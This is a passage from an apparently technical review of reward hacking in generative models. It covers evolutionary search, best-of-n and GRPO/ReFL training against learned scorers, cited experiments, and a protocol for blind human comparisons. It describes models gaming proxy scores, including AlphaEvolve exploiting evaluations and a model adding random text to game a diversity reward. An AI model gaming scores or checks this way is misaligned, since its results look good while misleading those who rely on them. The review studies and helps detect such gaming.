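| Qwen3-VL-8B, "Thinking" version | 0.76 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no reasoning before the choice | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best measure of complexity | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Random order (expected) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

The two best judges' top fives included none of the artist's top five, and their top tens included one of the artist's top ten, which is about what a random order would give. They could still reach a correlation of about 0.80 because messy drawings are easy to tell from structured ones. Telling them apart is enough to make progress early in a search. Once the messy drawings are gone, though, the scorer's ranking may have little to do with the artist's taste, and a small bias can determine which drawings are used to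 produce the next generation.

Some of the disagreement may come from the artist's ranking. Each drawing appeared in only 30 of the artist's comparisons on average, so the order of the best few is uncertain.

The artist then used both scorers to evolve new drawings. Changing CLIP-IQA's prompts made little difference, and asking for an "insect-like form" did not produce insects. With Qwen, the artist had more control and found several butterfly-like designs. Qwen took about 16 minutes to compare all the pairs in the set of 100, or about a minute for each generation of 26. CLIP-IQA scored the whole set in less than a second.

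Qwen was the judge in the runs that drifted towards dark, dense drawings despite the artist's instructions. One example prompt includes an instruction to rank "mostly dark blobs" lower. The general art-critic prompt worked better than prompts that asked for an insect, a bird or a tree.

Krol and McCormack point out that comparing each drawing with many others reduces the effect of a single misjudgement. CLIP-IQA lacked this safeguard, and in one case scored a poor drawing 0.86 and a good one 0.84. But repeated comparisons only average out errors that vary from one comparison to the next. If Qwen slightly favours denser drawings every time, making 25 comparisons per drawing will cause the results to reflect that preference more consistently.

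The drift may also come from mutation. Random settings often produce messy drawings, so mutation could make the population denser even if the judge's scores did not favour density. A control run with randomly chosen parents would separate the two explanations. Krol and McCormack did not report one, measure density or run a blind comparison of early and late drawings.

Changing the wording of a prompt may have little effect on what a judge selects. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* reports that simulated creatures evolved in similar ways when a vision-language model judged them by different adjectives. The researchers suggest that the model breaks each adjective down into several criteria of its own rather than applying it literally. People and the model had limited agreement on individual pairs, but the creatures' bodies and movements showed broadly similar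 tendencies when people made the choices. So a tendency that appears under many prompts is not necessarily one that people dislike.

### Evolved images that people preferred

Automatic selection can clearly improve images when the scorer detects faults that people also dislike. *EvolGAN* (Roziere, Teytaud and colleagues, 2020) searched the inputs of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image in one pass. Each step of the search copies the current list, the parent, and replaces some of its numbers with new random ones to make a child. The child replaces the parent if its image scores higher.

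The scorer, Koncept512, was trained on the human ratings in KonIQ-10k to predict the technical quality of photographs. People then compared the selected images with the generator's original ones without knowing which was which.

| Images | Search | Candidates | Selected image preferred | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | Random | 300 | 83.7% | 446 |
| Horses | Random | 300 | 70.4% | 115 |
| Artworks | Random | 300 | 69.2% | 224 |
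| Fashion | Small mutations | 40 or 320 | 74.1% | 58 |
| Fashion | Random | 40 or 320 | 61.4% | 57 |
| Mountains | Small mutations | 500 | 73.3% | 98 |
| Pokémon drawings | Small mutations | 6,000 | 56.3% | 92 |
| Pokémon drawings | Random | 20 | 0% | 24 |

The headline result for cats came from a test equivalent to random search, as Roziere and colleagues acknowledge, because every mutation replaced all the numbers. The result is still strong evidence that best-of-300 can please people, partly because the scorer helped to avoid the blurry or deformed animals that the generator sometimes produced. The tests on fashion and mountains are better evidence for evolution itself. On fashion, small mutations did better than random search, but with so few ratings the difference could be due to chance.

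The same scorer, Koncept512, failed badly on Pokémon drawings, which were unlike the photographs it was trained on. Random search with only 20 candidates selected dark, almost uniform images, which people never preferred. Small mutations avoided this and kept the results close to the original drawings, but produced no clear improvement.

Roziere and colleagues also tried AVA, a similar scorer that rates aesthetic rather than technical quality. People did not prefer the images it selected, which won 47% of comparisons for cats, 56% for artworks and 43% for mountains, none clearly different from 50%. The researchers suggest that people agree more about blur and brightness than about beauty. *EvolGAN* therefore succeeded mostly at removing technical faults, which is easier than satisfying taste.

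*ImageBreeder* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2025) applies a larger evolutionary search to a diffusion model, evolving a population of 30 images for 15 generations with ImageReward as the scorer. Crossover blends two images or joins parts of their internal representations. The diffusion model then partly redraws the result to match the prompt. A run produces 465 images, including the first generation.

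Evolution achieved a higher ImageReward score than the best of 465 random images on seven of nine prompts. ImageReward also guided the search, and no people rated the images, so the test shows only that evolution can raise the proxy score more than random sampling. Crossover was not essential, as the versions that used it showed no statistically clear difference from a version that used mutation alone.

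One prompt describes a bicycle without naming it: "a vehicle composed of two wheels". The best image in the first generation showed a recognisable bicycle with some flaws. The evolved image scored higher but added a driver's cabin, apparently because the search overemphasised "vehicle". Sobania and colleagues call this reward hacking. For "a yellow colored giraffe", all the images got similar low scores, even those that showed a yellow giraffe, so the search had little to guide it and barely changed the picture.

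He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, tested a method called EvoSearch on images and videos. It first evolves the starting noise and then the unfinished outputs. A child's starting noise is

√(1 − β²) × parent + β × fresh noise

with β set to 0.3, so the child keeps about 95% of each of the parent's values and adds some fresh noise. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, which keeps the child's noise as variable as the generator expects. Scoring uses fully finished images or videos, avoiding the errors that come from estimating them early.

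In a study by He and colleagues, hired annotators judged videos made from 200 prompts. EvoSearch had higher win rates than best-of-n and particle sampling on visual quality, motion, match to the prompt and overall quality. Particle sampling copies promising unfinished outputs and drops the others. All three methods used the same scorer, so this is direct human evidence that evolution can make better use of a scorer than simpler searches do.

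He and colleagues also checked the videos with automatic measures that had not guided the search. They measured six categories for each of two video generators, giving 12 results per method. Compared with the unsearched generator, EvoSearch lowered four of the 12 results, best-of-n lowered six and particle sampling lowered seven. For the Wan generator, EvoSearch raised the average from 46.6 to 48.7, but the score for obeying basic physics, which the scorer did not reward, fell from 64.4 to 57.5.

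### An archive of niches

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) introduced an evolutionary method, QDAIF, that collects varied texts instead of looking for a single winner. In one of its tests, the task is to write a story about a spy and a politician. The search keeps an archive with 20 niches on a scale from romance to horror, and each niche holds the best story found so far for that part of the scale. One step works like this:

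1. Pick a story from the archive at random and put it in a prompt as an example, so that a language model writes a similar one.
2. Ask a second language model whether the new story is a good one on the requested topic. The quality score depends on how probable "yes" is compared with "no".
3. Ask in the same way whether it is romance or horror, which determines its niche.
4. Keep the story if the niche is empty or if the story already there has a lower score.

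A horror story therefore never competes with a romance. Each run repeated these steps 2,000 times, and the researchers then added up the best quality score from each niche. QDAIF's total was clearly higher than those of the four other methods in the main comparison.

People then rated five texts from each method on each of three tasks. The five came from different niches, and each was the highest-scoring text the method had found in its niche. Two people rated each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it.

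| Method | How it works | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Samples repeatedly from a prompt with the same hand-chosen examples | 4.13 |
| QDAIF | Evolves texts within an archive of niches | 3.90 |
| Quality-only evolution | Draws examples from the 100 highest-scoring texts | 3.53 |
| Shuffled prompt | Same as the fixed prompt, but changes the order of the examples | 3.50 |
| Random search | Adds every new text to the pool of examples | 3.30 |

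The fixed prompt amounts to best-of-n within each niche, and people rated its texts slightly higher than the evolved ones. Each average covers only 15 texts, and the two readers of a text differed by 0.9 points on average, so the gap of 0.23 could easily be chance. Still, QDAIF led clearly in the model's scores but not in the human ratings of quality. On a combined human measure of quality and variety, QDAIF and the fixed prompt were nearly equal, at 0.772 and 0.767.

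The raters were authors of the paper and selected colleagues. They were not told which method produced each text, which reduces the risk of bias, but they may have recognised a method's style or shared the project's idea of a good text. Readers from outside the project could have rated the texts differently.

Human ratings generally rose with the model's quality score, but the link was much weaker among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that some of these texts contained phrases that raised the model's score but did not appeal to people. A simpler explanation is that the scores in this range are nearly identical, so even a scorer that was not being exploited might be unable to rank the texts. Either way, selecting further among texts that already score at least 0.995 would be unlikely to help.

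Changing the starting texts gives stronger evidence of a gap between score and taste. When QDAIF began with texts the model had written without examples, instead of hand-written ones, the totals for the archive were not clearly different, but the average human rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23.

### Does diversity protect against exploitation?

An archive reduces selection pressure because each candidate competes with fewer others. How much this helps depends on where the exploits are. In Gans's example, 2% of outputs exploit the scorer and outscore all the others. If a search samples 2,000 texts at random and they all compete for one place, an exploit is almost certain to win. If the texts are spread evenly over 20 niches, each niche has 100 candidates and an 87% chance of ending up with an exploit, so on average only two or three niches would end up without one. But if the exploit works only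 in horror stories, most of the other niches are safe.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports a flaw of the first kind, which appeared when a simpler scorer replaced the language-model judge. This scorer rated each text by its similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts were very close to that phrase, even though the search still used an archive. Across four versions of the search, average human ratings ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 with this scorer and from 1.7 to 4.3 with the language-model judge, which led to higher ratings in every version. Each average covers only five texts, but near-copies of the phrase are an obvious exploit.

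The search also promotes diversity only in the features that someone has chosen. When the niches ranged from stories with a heroic spy to stories with a heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the spy and the politician interacted.

He et al. claim that EvoSearch reduces reward hacking "to some extent" because it keeps its candidates more varied. They generated 10 images for each of 10 prompts and measured the average distance between the images' CLIP features, which was 1.34 for EvoSearch, 0.94 for particle sampling and 0.62 for best-of-n. EvoSearch also had the highest ImageReward score. When CLIP similarity guided the search, EvoSearch lowered the aesthetic predictor's score less than particle sampling did.

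These results fit the claim, but the methods differ in more than diversity. A better test would run the same search with and without a mechanism for diversity and ask people to judge the outputs. The comparison between QDAIF and quality-only evolution comes closest. The archive's advantage of 0.37 points is encouraging, but 15 texts per method are too few to settle the question.

A better-supported benefit of diversity is that it helps a search find things at all. Earle and colleagues report that earlier attempts to evolve known Picbreeder images failed when they optimised for a single goal, and that adding a search for diversity helped. An archive also gives a person 20 options instead of one, so they can reject an exploit that scored highly.

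A model can also game a measure of diversity. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded both correct final answers and diverse responses. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random text. When the researchers multiplied the diversity reward by the response's similarity to the question, the model switched to random text that superficially resembled the question. The problem did not occur when a learned scorer judged the whole response.

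*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a training method that rewards diversity only when a response's quality score passes a threshold for that prompt. The threshold can keep out gibberish, but the quality score also comes from a learned scorer, so a response that fools the scorer would also pass. Both of these studies trained the generator, but an evolutionary search that rewarded variety could have the same problem.

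### Evolution with a language-model judge

Searches for better text often use language models both to write the text and to judge it. In another QDAIF experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, sorted them by genre and tone, and rated their quality. The evolved archive scored 130, compared with 76 for 200 independently written poems. GPT-4's ratings of the same poem varied by at most one point out of ten, but this consistency is not evidence that readers would agree with the ratings.

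Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, tried to make this kind of judging more reliable. One language model divides the user's instruction into requirements that the judge can check, such as whether a chart has a title. Another writes four candidate solutions. The judge, GPT-4o, marks each requirement as met or not met, and a candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets. The better half become parents, and the writing model uses the judge's written criticism to decide what to change. The main experiments ran for three rounds.

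The average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 on BigGen, a set of tasks that includes reasoning and planning, and from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100 on a chart-drawing benchmark. The judge agent that guided the selection also produced these scores, although the charts had reference images for comparison. The paper reports no human ratings, so the gains show that the search raised the judge's scores, but not that people would prefer the results.

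The starting scores also came from a single attempt. A fairer comparison would give the original model as many attempts as the evolutionary search used and keep the best one. On the chart benchmark, the evolutionary search cost about 17 times as much as the single attempt.

Zhao and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by adding noise to chart images or increasing the randomness of its answers. Its scores stayed very similar, with reliability coefficients of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. These tests would not detect a consistent bias, because a judge that overrated every dark drawing by the same amount would still give similar scores each time.

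Removing the written criticism lowered the chart score from 59.9 to 54.3. With only a numerical score, the search has to find what the judge rewards by trial and error. Written criticism provides that information directly, which helps when the judge is right but could also lead the search to the judge's biases sooner.

On a software benchmark, evolution increased the share of requirements met from 48.5% to 61.9% but did not increase the number of tasks fully solved, which fell from two to one out of 55 (3.64% to 1.82%). A drop of one task may be due to chance.

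Precise requirements can have loopholes as well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes researchers' experience with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models mutate programs to solve mathematical problems. The system often failed by exploiting the evaluation. One user reported that it had changed the meaning of a list's length. Before each search began, a second model reviewed the evaluation for known loopholes. It caught many, but the search still found others.

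*StorySpark* (2026) evolves story premises one part at a time, such as the background, a character, an event or the ending, while keeping the earlier parts fixed. This makes candidates easier to compare and ties each change in the score to a particular choice. If the score rose because every story had acquired the same twist, a reader could trace the rise to the part that introduced it.

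## Training the generator on the score

A search leaves the generator unchanged, so if best-of-96 picks a garish picture of a cat, later pictures of tractors are unaffected. Training changes the generator's weights, the numbers that determine all its outputs, so an update that raises the score by making one picture more colourful will often make others more colourful too. This change persists after the scorer is switched off.

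### One step of group-based training

Many recent experiments use group-based reinforcement learning, often called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). One step works like this:

1. The generator makes a group of images for each of several prompts. Ban and colleagues use 48 prompts and 24 images per prompt, or 1,152 images per step.
2. The scorer scores every image.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. This gives the image's advantage.
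4. The program adjusts the weights so that images with a positive advantage become more likely for that prompt and those with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose the four images in a group score 0.26, 0.27, 0.28 and 0.31. The mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is about 0.019, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the fourth image more likely and the first two less likely, and the third has no effect.

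GRPO usually adds random noise at each step of a diffusion model's denoising chain so that it can calculate how probable that step was. It then raises the probability of every step in a high-scoring chain. To prevent sudden changes, it normally uses clipping, which ignores any further increase once a step's probability has risen by more than a set fraction.

Some images in a group nearly always score above its average, even if people would like them all equally. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that CLIP and HPSv2.1 give very similar scores to images made from the same prompt, and that dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. If the four scores were 0.2798, 0.2799, 0.2800 and 0.2803, the advantages would be the same as before. Once a group's images no longer differ much in quality,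 most of what the generator learns may therefore come from the scorer's quirks. Ban and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which magnifies small differences less.

### One step of reward-gradient training

Reward-gradient training needs no groups. It works like gradient search, except that it changes the generator's weights instead of the starting noise. The team behind ImageReward introduced a widely used version called ReFL. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, implement one step as follows:

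1. Take a prompt and random starting noise.
2. Run most of the 40 denoising steps normally, stopping somewhere between steps 30 and 39.
3. Estimate the finished image from that point, keeping a record of the calculation.
4. Score the estimate, then work backwards through the scorer and the recorded calculation to find how each weight affected the score.
5. Adjust the weights to raise the score.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) lists two drawbacks of this kind of training. The first is memory use, which can be reduced by recording only the end of the chain. The second is that the score must have a usable gradient. A count of objects does not have one, so the experimenter must first train a differentiable model to imitate the count. That model introduces its own errors, which the generator can then exploit.

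### Janus-Pro under four scorers

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images. They used four set-ups:

- HPS, which predicts human preference
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt
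- HPS and Grounding DINO together

They trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight automatic measures, including several that played no part in the training.

With the smaller, one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, training on a scorer mainly improved similar measures. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for including the right objects and matching the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did roughly the opposite. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated.

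Hong and colleagues plot the HPS run only up to step 1,200 because its metrics began to collapse shortly afterwards. If the HPS score was among them, the collapse was a breakdown in training rather than overoptimisation, because the proxy score keeps rising during overoptimisation. The prompt-matching measures fell earlier, while the HPS score was still rising, which is better evidence of exploitation.

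The images reflected what each scorer rewards. Training on HPS produced striking colours and vibrant backgrounds, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Images from all four set-ups had structural defects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why no scorer prevented these defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair shared a prompt, and human annotators had labelled one clean and the other defective. A scorer is correct if it gives the clean image the higher score, and a tie counts as half a correct answer in the table.

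| Scorer | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor did worse than guessing, by a margin that chance would not easily explain, so training on it could encourage defects. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, but were right in about three quarters of the remaining pairs. Training a generator on them therefore does little to either discourage or encourage defects.

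It is less clear that training caused the defects. Scores from ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' defect detector, did not meaningfully improve during any of the runs. This suggests that training failed to remove defects, but the original Janus-Pro may already have produced many of them.

### Training with ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward scores an image by prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, to answer whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues improved the question's wording with an automatic procedure that found images scored wrongly with the current wording, had a language model suggest changes, and kept the wordings that worked best. One resulting prompt includes instructions to look for irregular lighting and blending errors but to ignore intentional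 surreal elements.

This took only about 200 labelled images. The researchers don't describe a separate test set, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be partly due to tuning the prompt on the same images used to measure it.

They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four set-ups and to T2I-R1, an existing recipe that combines several scorers. GPT-4o rated the resulting images on WISE, a benchmark that tests whether images reflect knowledge about the world. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings for the HPS runs (higher is better).

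| Janus-Pro version | Trained on | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Nothing further | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1 billion parameters | HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 1 billion parameters | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion parameters | Nothing further | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion parameters | HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
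| 7 billion parameters | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised the realism mark in all five set-ups and for both sizes of Janus-Pro. The aesthetic mark fell whenever HPS was also a scorer, probably because the colours became less intense.

Training the smaller model on HPS alone improved all three of GPT-4o's marks, despite the defects in the images. The larger model is a clearer case of exploitation because its images became more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt.

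ArtifactReward also mostly did better on two other benchmarks, which use fine-tuned models as judges. On EvalAlign, the larger model's faithfulness score fell from 0.87 to 0.85 after training on HPS and rose to 1.07 when ArtifactReward was added. People labelled the 202 pairs but did not compare images from the trained generators. The results therefore show that several automatic judges scored the images as more realistic, but not that people would prefer them.

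### What the exploits look like

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained on both preference scorers and rule-based checks in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) used reward gradients in *ImageReFL*.

| Pattern | Trained on | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Oversaturated colours and vibrant backgrounds | HPS | Hong and colleagues |
| People nobody asked for; drift towards anime | DiNa-LRM, a preference scorer built from a diffusion model | Liu and colleagues |
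| Attractive images centred on people, with details from the prompt missing | HPSv3 | *AutoRubric-T2I* |
| Recurring styles, colours and visual templates | Preference scorers | Liang and colleagues |
| Similar faces and recurring spots of light | HPSv2.1 | Sorokin and colleagues |
| Generic decoration | Arena's scorer | Ban and colleagues |
| Missing or simplified backgrounds | GenEval, a set of object checks | Liang and colleagues |

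A generator trained on a preference scorer tends to add things that voters often liked. Liu and colleagues noticed that their scorer gave higher scores to images with people, and the generator began putting people into scenes that didn't call for them.

Training a generator on rule-based checks tends to make it leave things out. GenEval checks the number, colour and position of objects, so a generator can omit the background without lowering its score. Ban and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained only on a checklist of each prompt's requirements. The images lost detail and sometimes the requested style, and Gemini 3.5 Flash picked them over the original generator's images in only 36.6% of comparisons.

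The direction of the drift depends on the scorer and the training set-up. Liu and colleagues' generator drifted towards anime when the prompt didn't ask for realism, while Ban and colleagues' generator drifted towards photorealism. A list of warning signs compiled for one scorer may therefore miss the changes that training on another produces.

Most of these reports rest on selected examples. Ban and colleagues were more systematic and examined 205 failures from one trained generator, but their study cannot establish how much more common a pattern became. Measuring that would require counting, for example, unrequested people in images made before and after training.

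### When the held-out score turns

Liu and colleagues trained on their own scorer and tracked PickScore as a held-out measure. Early in group-based training, both scores rose together. Later, PickScore stalled or fell while the training score fluctuated or levelled off. They do not say at which step this change happened, but their examples of unrequested people and anime come from step 780, when the generator had produced about 450,000 images at 576 per step. In ReFL runs of only 150 steps, the two scores rose together, with no obvious sign of exploitation.

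Quality can also start to fall much sooner. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, on a preference scorer alone. The score kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then fell. They tested the generator at steps 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 and reported the best result from each run. The table shows how often automatic judges preferred the trained generator's images to the original generator's.

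| Scorer | According to Gemini 3.5 Flash | According to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's scorer | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |

So even the best checkpoints did not clearly improve on the original generator. With a second generator, Ideogram 4, Gemini preferred the trained version in only 26.6% of comparisons after training on Arena's scorer and 33.4% after training on PickScore.

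Training on a learned scorer can still produce images that people like. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev using Arena's scorer combined with checks on the content of the images, and the model's rating in blind public votes rose from 1,133 to 1,202. A 69-point gap means voters would choose the new version over the original about 60% of the time. The votes came from the same website that supplied the scorer's training data, so the result may not carry over to people with different tastes.

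Step numbers from different experiments are not directly comparable, because some steps use more images or change the weights more. *AutoRubric-T2I* shows an image that exploits the scorer after 500 steps of training on HPSv3, while Liang and colleagues report that exploits of rule-based checks can appear very early. A KL penalty also delays exploitation. But when Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without the penalty at similar scores, they saw similar exploits, much as Gao and colleagues had found with text.

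### What training reaches that selection cannot

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the original generator. Training has no such limit, because each step adds to the changes made by earlier steps.

Suppose one image in 10,000 contains an odd lighting effect that the scorer scores very highly. A best-of-96 search would include such an image about 1% of the time. A training run with 1,152 images per step would produce one roughly every nine steps, and each one would make the effect a little more common. Once the effect appeared in one image in 1,000, about two steps in three would include at least one example. If its odds then grew by 10% per step, it would be in half of all images about 73 steps later.

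Training can do the same for a rare feature that people like, so that a user needs only one image instead of a search through hundreds. But if training spreads an exploit, the user can't avoid it by choosing a different candidate, because most of the candidates contain it.

### How variety disappears

A scorer that looks at one image at a time has no way to reward variety. If training includes a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result is a generator that produces each image with probability proportional to

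(original probability) × exp(score / β)

Suppose two portraits were equally common before training and score 0.80 and 0.81. With β = 0.01, the second becomes 2.7 times as common as the first, and with β = 0.001, about 22,000 times as common. Without a penalty, the generator gets the highest average score by producing only the top-scoring image for each prompt, even if people like hundreds of others just as much.

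Sorokin and colleagues saw this narrowing when they trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with ReFL. As training continued, faces became more alike and the same spots of light appeared in the backgrounds.

One way to recover some variety is to use the original generator for the early denoising steps and the trained one for the rest. The early steps largely determine an image's composition and the poses of the people in it. ReFL calculates gradients only near the end of denoising, but it changes weights that every step uses, so it can also affect the layout.

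Variety here is the average distance between the features of images made from the same prompt. For SDXL trained on HPSv2.1, switching from the original model to the trained one halfway through generation raised variety from 0.153 to 0.232, so much of the lost variety had come from the trained model's influence on the early steps. The switch lowered the HPSv2.1 score from 39.3 to 37.0 but slightly raised PickScore, which was not used in training.

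*Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes repeated structures and lost diversity to training methods that apply one final score equally to all denoising steps, even though early and late steps have different functions.

Sorokin and colleagues also developed ImageReFL, a training method that adds noise to real images and trains the generator to improve them during the final steps. The original generator can then handle most of the steps (35 of 40 for SDXL). In a user study, 20 participants cast 4,800 votes comparing rows of images from ReFL and ImageReFL, shown in random order.

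| Generator and scorer | ImageReFL more varied | ImageReFL more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 74.0% | 45.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 68.5% | 72.3% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 77.3% | 68.8% |

With SDXL, ReFL's images had a higher HPSv2.1 score than ImageReFL's, 39.3 against 37.0, but people usually found ImageReFL's more attractive, which is direct evidence of a gap between the score and human taste. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReFL's images also scored higher, and people slightly preferred them.

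The participants saw several images at once, so repetition may have made ReFL's rows less attractive. Someone who saw only one image from each method might have chosen differently. The study also did not include the original generators, so it doesn't show whether ReFL made the images worse than before training.

### Are reward gradients easier to exploit?

Several researchers suspect that reward gradients make exploitation easier, a hypothesis that Hong and colleagues attribute to a 2024 study of reinforcement learning for diffusion models. A gradient points towards whatever raises the score, including changes that people would barely notice. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats these exploits as an adversarial weakness of the scorer. Group-based training never uses the scorer's gradient, so an exploit has to appear in a generated image before training can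 reinforce it.

But the two approaches estimate the same gradient on average if both use the same random denoising process, as Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) point out in *ReDiF*. Any difference in how much they exploit the scorer must then come from how they estimate that gradient. Reinforcement learning relies on noisy samples, which blur small irregularities in the score, and clipping limits each update.

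Tighkhorshid and colleagues also ran a fairly controlled comparison, in which both training methods had the same scorer, starting weights and training budget. They trained generators that use 5 or 8 denoising steps to imitate slower ones that use 50 or 256. The score measured how closely the fast generator's image matched the slow one's, using either CLIP alone or four image models together. The table shows FID, which measures how far the overall statistics of a set of generated images are from those of real photographs. Lower is better, and the ranges are standard deviations across repeated runs.

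| Test images | Scorer | Reinforcement learning | Reward gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.8 ± 2.0 | 21.7 ± 1.3 |
| ImageNet | Four models | 18.6 ± 1.6 | 19.8 ± 0.2 |
| COCO | CLIP | 27.4 ± 0.8 | 31.8 ± 0.2 |
| COCO | Four models | 26.4 ± 0.8 | 29.6 ± 0.6 |

Reinforcement learning did better in every case, though the ImageNet differences could be due to chance. The reward-gradient version also used a denoising process without added noise and calculated gradients through only part of it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient.

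A lower FID doesn't necessarily mean less exploitation, because reinforcement learning may have learned the task better. The score measured imitation rather than taste, and nobody asked people to judge the images. Reinforcement learning could also exploit the score when training continued past the planned budget. The score could keep rising after quality had levelled off, and artifacts appeared.

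A fairer test would use both methods to reach the same score on the same scorer, then ask people to compare the images. Without such a test, the hypothesis is plausible but unproven. Reinforcement learning does not reliably prevent gaming, since it produced Janus-Pro's oversaturated colours, the unrequested people and the missing backgrounds.

Even the safeguards built into this training can fail. *GRPO-Guard* examined clipping in Flow-GRPO, a group-based method for training image generators. Clipping is supposed to limit how much training raises the probability of high-scoring images, but a bias in the calculation prevented this at every denoising step. The generator that learned to exploit the scorer settled the layout too early, often drew little more than the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, and left visible noise in the finished image.

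*GRPO-Guard* corrects the calculation so that clipping works in both directions. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images for each of two tasks, one based on object checks and the other on rendering text. They clearly favoured the corrected method over the original ones for both image quality and overall quality. How easily reinforcement learning exploits a scorer may therefore depend as much on such details as on whether training uses the scorer's gradient.

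## Designing human comparisons that detect a gamed score

A blind comparison of outputs from early and late in the optimisation can show whether people still prefer what the score favours. Many published checks compare a finished system only with its starting point, or collect many votes on very few prompts. The first approach can hide that an intermediate version was better, and the second makes the result look more certain than it is.

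### The check, step by step

1. Save the outputs at several levels of selection, for example at best-of-1, 4, 16 and 64, or at every tenth generation. Don't replace any of them later.
2. Use the same prompts at every level. Choose prompts that played no part in training the scorer or tuning the search.
3. Pair outputs that came from the same prompt at different levels.
4. Strip out file names and other clues, shuffle the pairs, and decide at random which output goes on the left.
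5. Ask which output the rater prefers overall and, as a separate question, which one matches the prompt better. Allow "no preference" as an answer to both.
6. Plot the later outputs' win rate against their proxy score.

The two questions can have different answers. In *POET* (2025), a model learned over several rounds to rewrite prompts for image generators, with GPT-4o as the judge. After the sixth round, image quality and aesthetics got worse while the match to the prompt kept improving. A combined question would make this difference harder to see. In *HPSv3++* (2026), annotators chose the image that "better matches the prompt and exhibits better overall visual quality", but neither choice is right when one image matches better and the other looks better.

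Letting raters declare a tie helps to explain a win rate near 50%. If 80% of raters choose a tie, the later outputs look about as good as the earlier ones, but if only 5% do, people see a difference and disagree about whether they like it. The website that supplied PickScore's training data also let visitors declare a tie, and its operators removed users who answered very quickly or at random, according to *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026).

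The proxy score makes a better horizontal axis than KL divergence for a plot of human preference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) optimised summaries of Reddit posts with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. When the two methods reached the same average score, labellers found their summaries about equally good, although reinforcement learning had produced a larger KL divergence from the starting model.

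Wahi recommends reporting the score and the independent measure separately, because the size of the gap between them depends on the score's units. In one of his examples, a change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system was meant to identify defects, and its precision at doing so did not change. On the plot, this change would move the system far to the right but not up.

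### Which outputs to show

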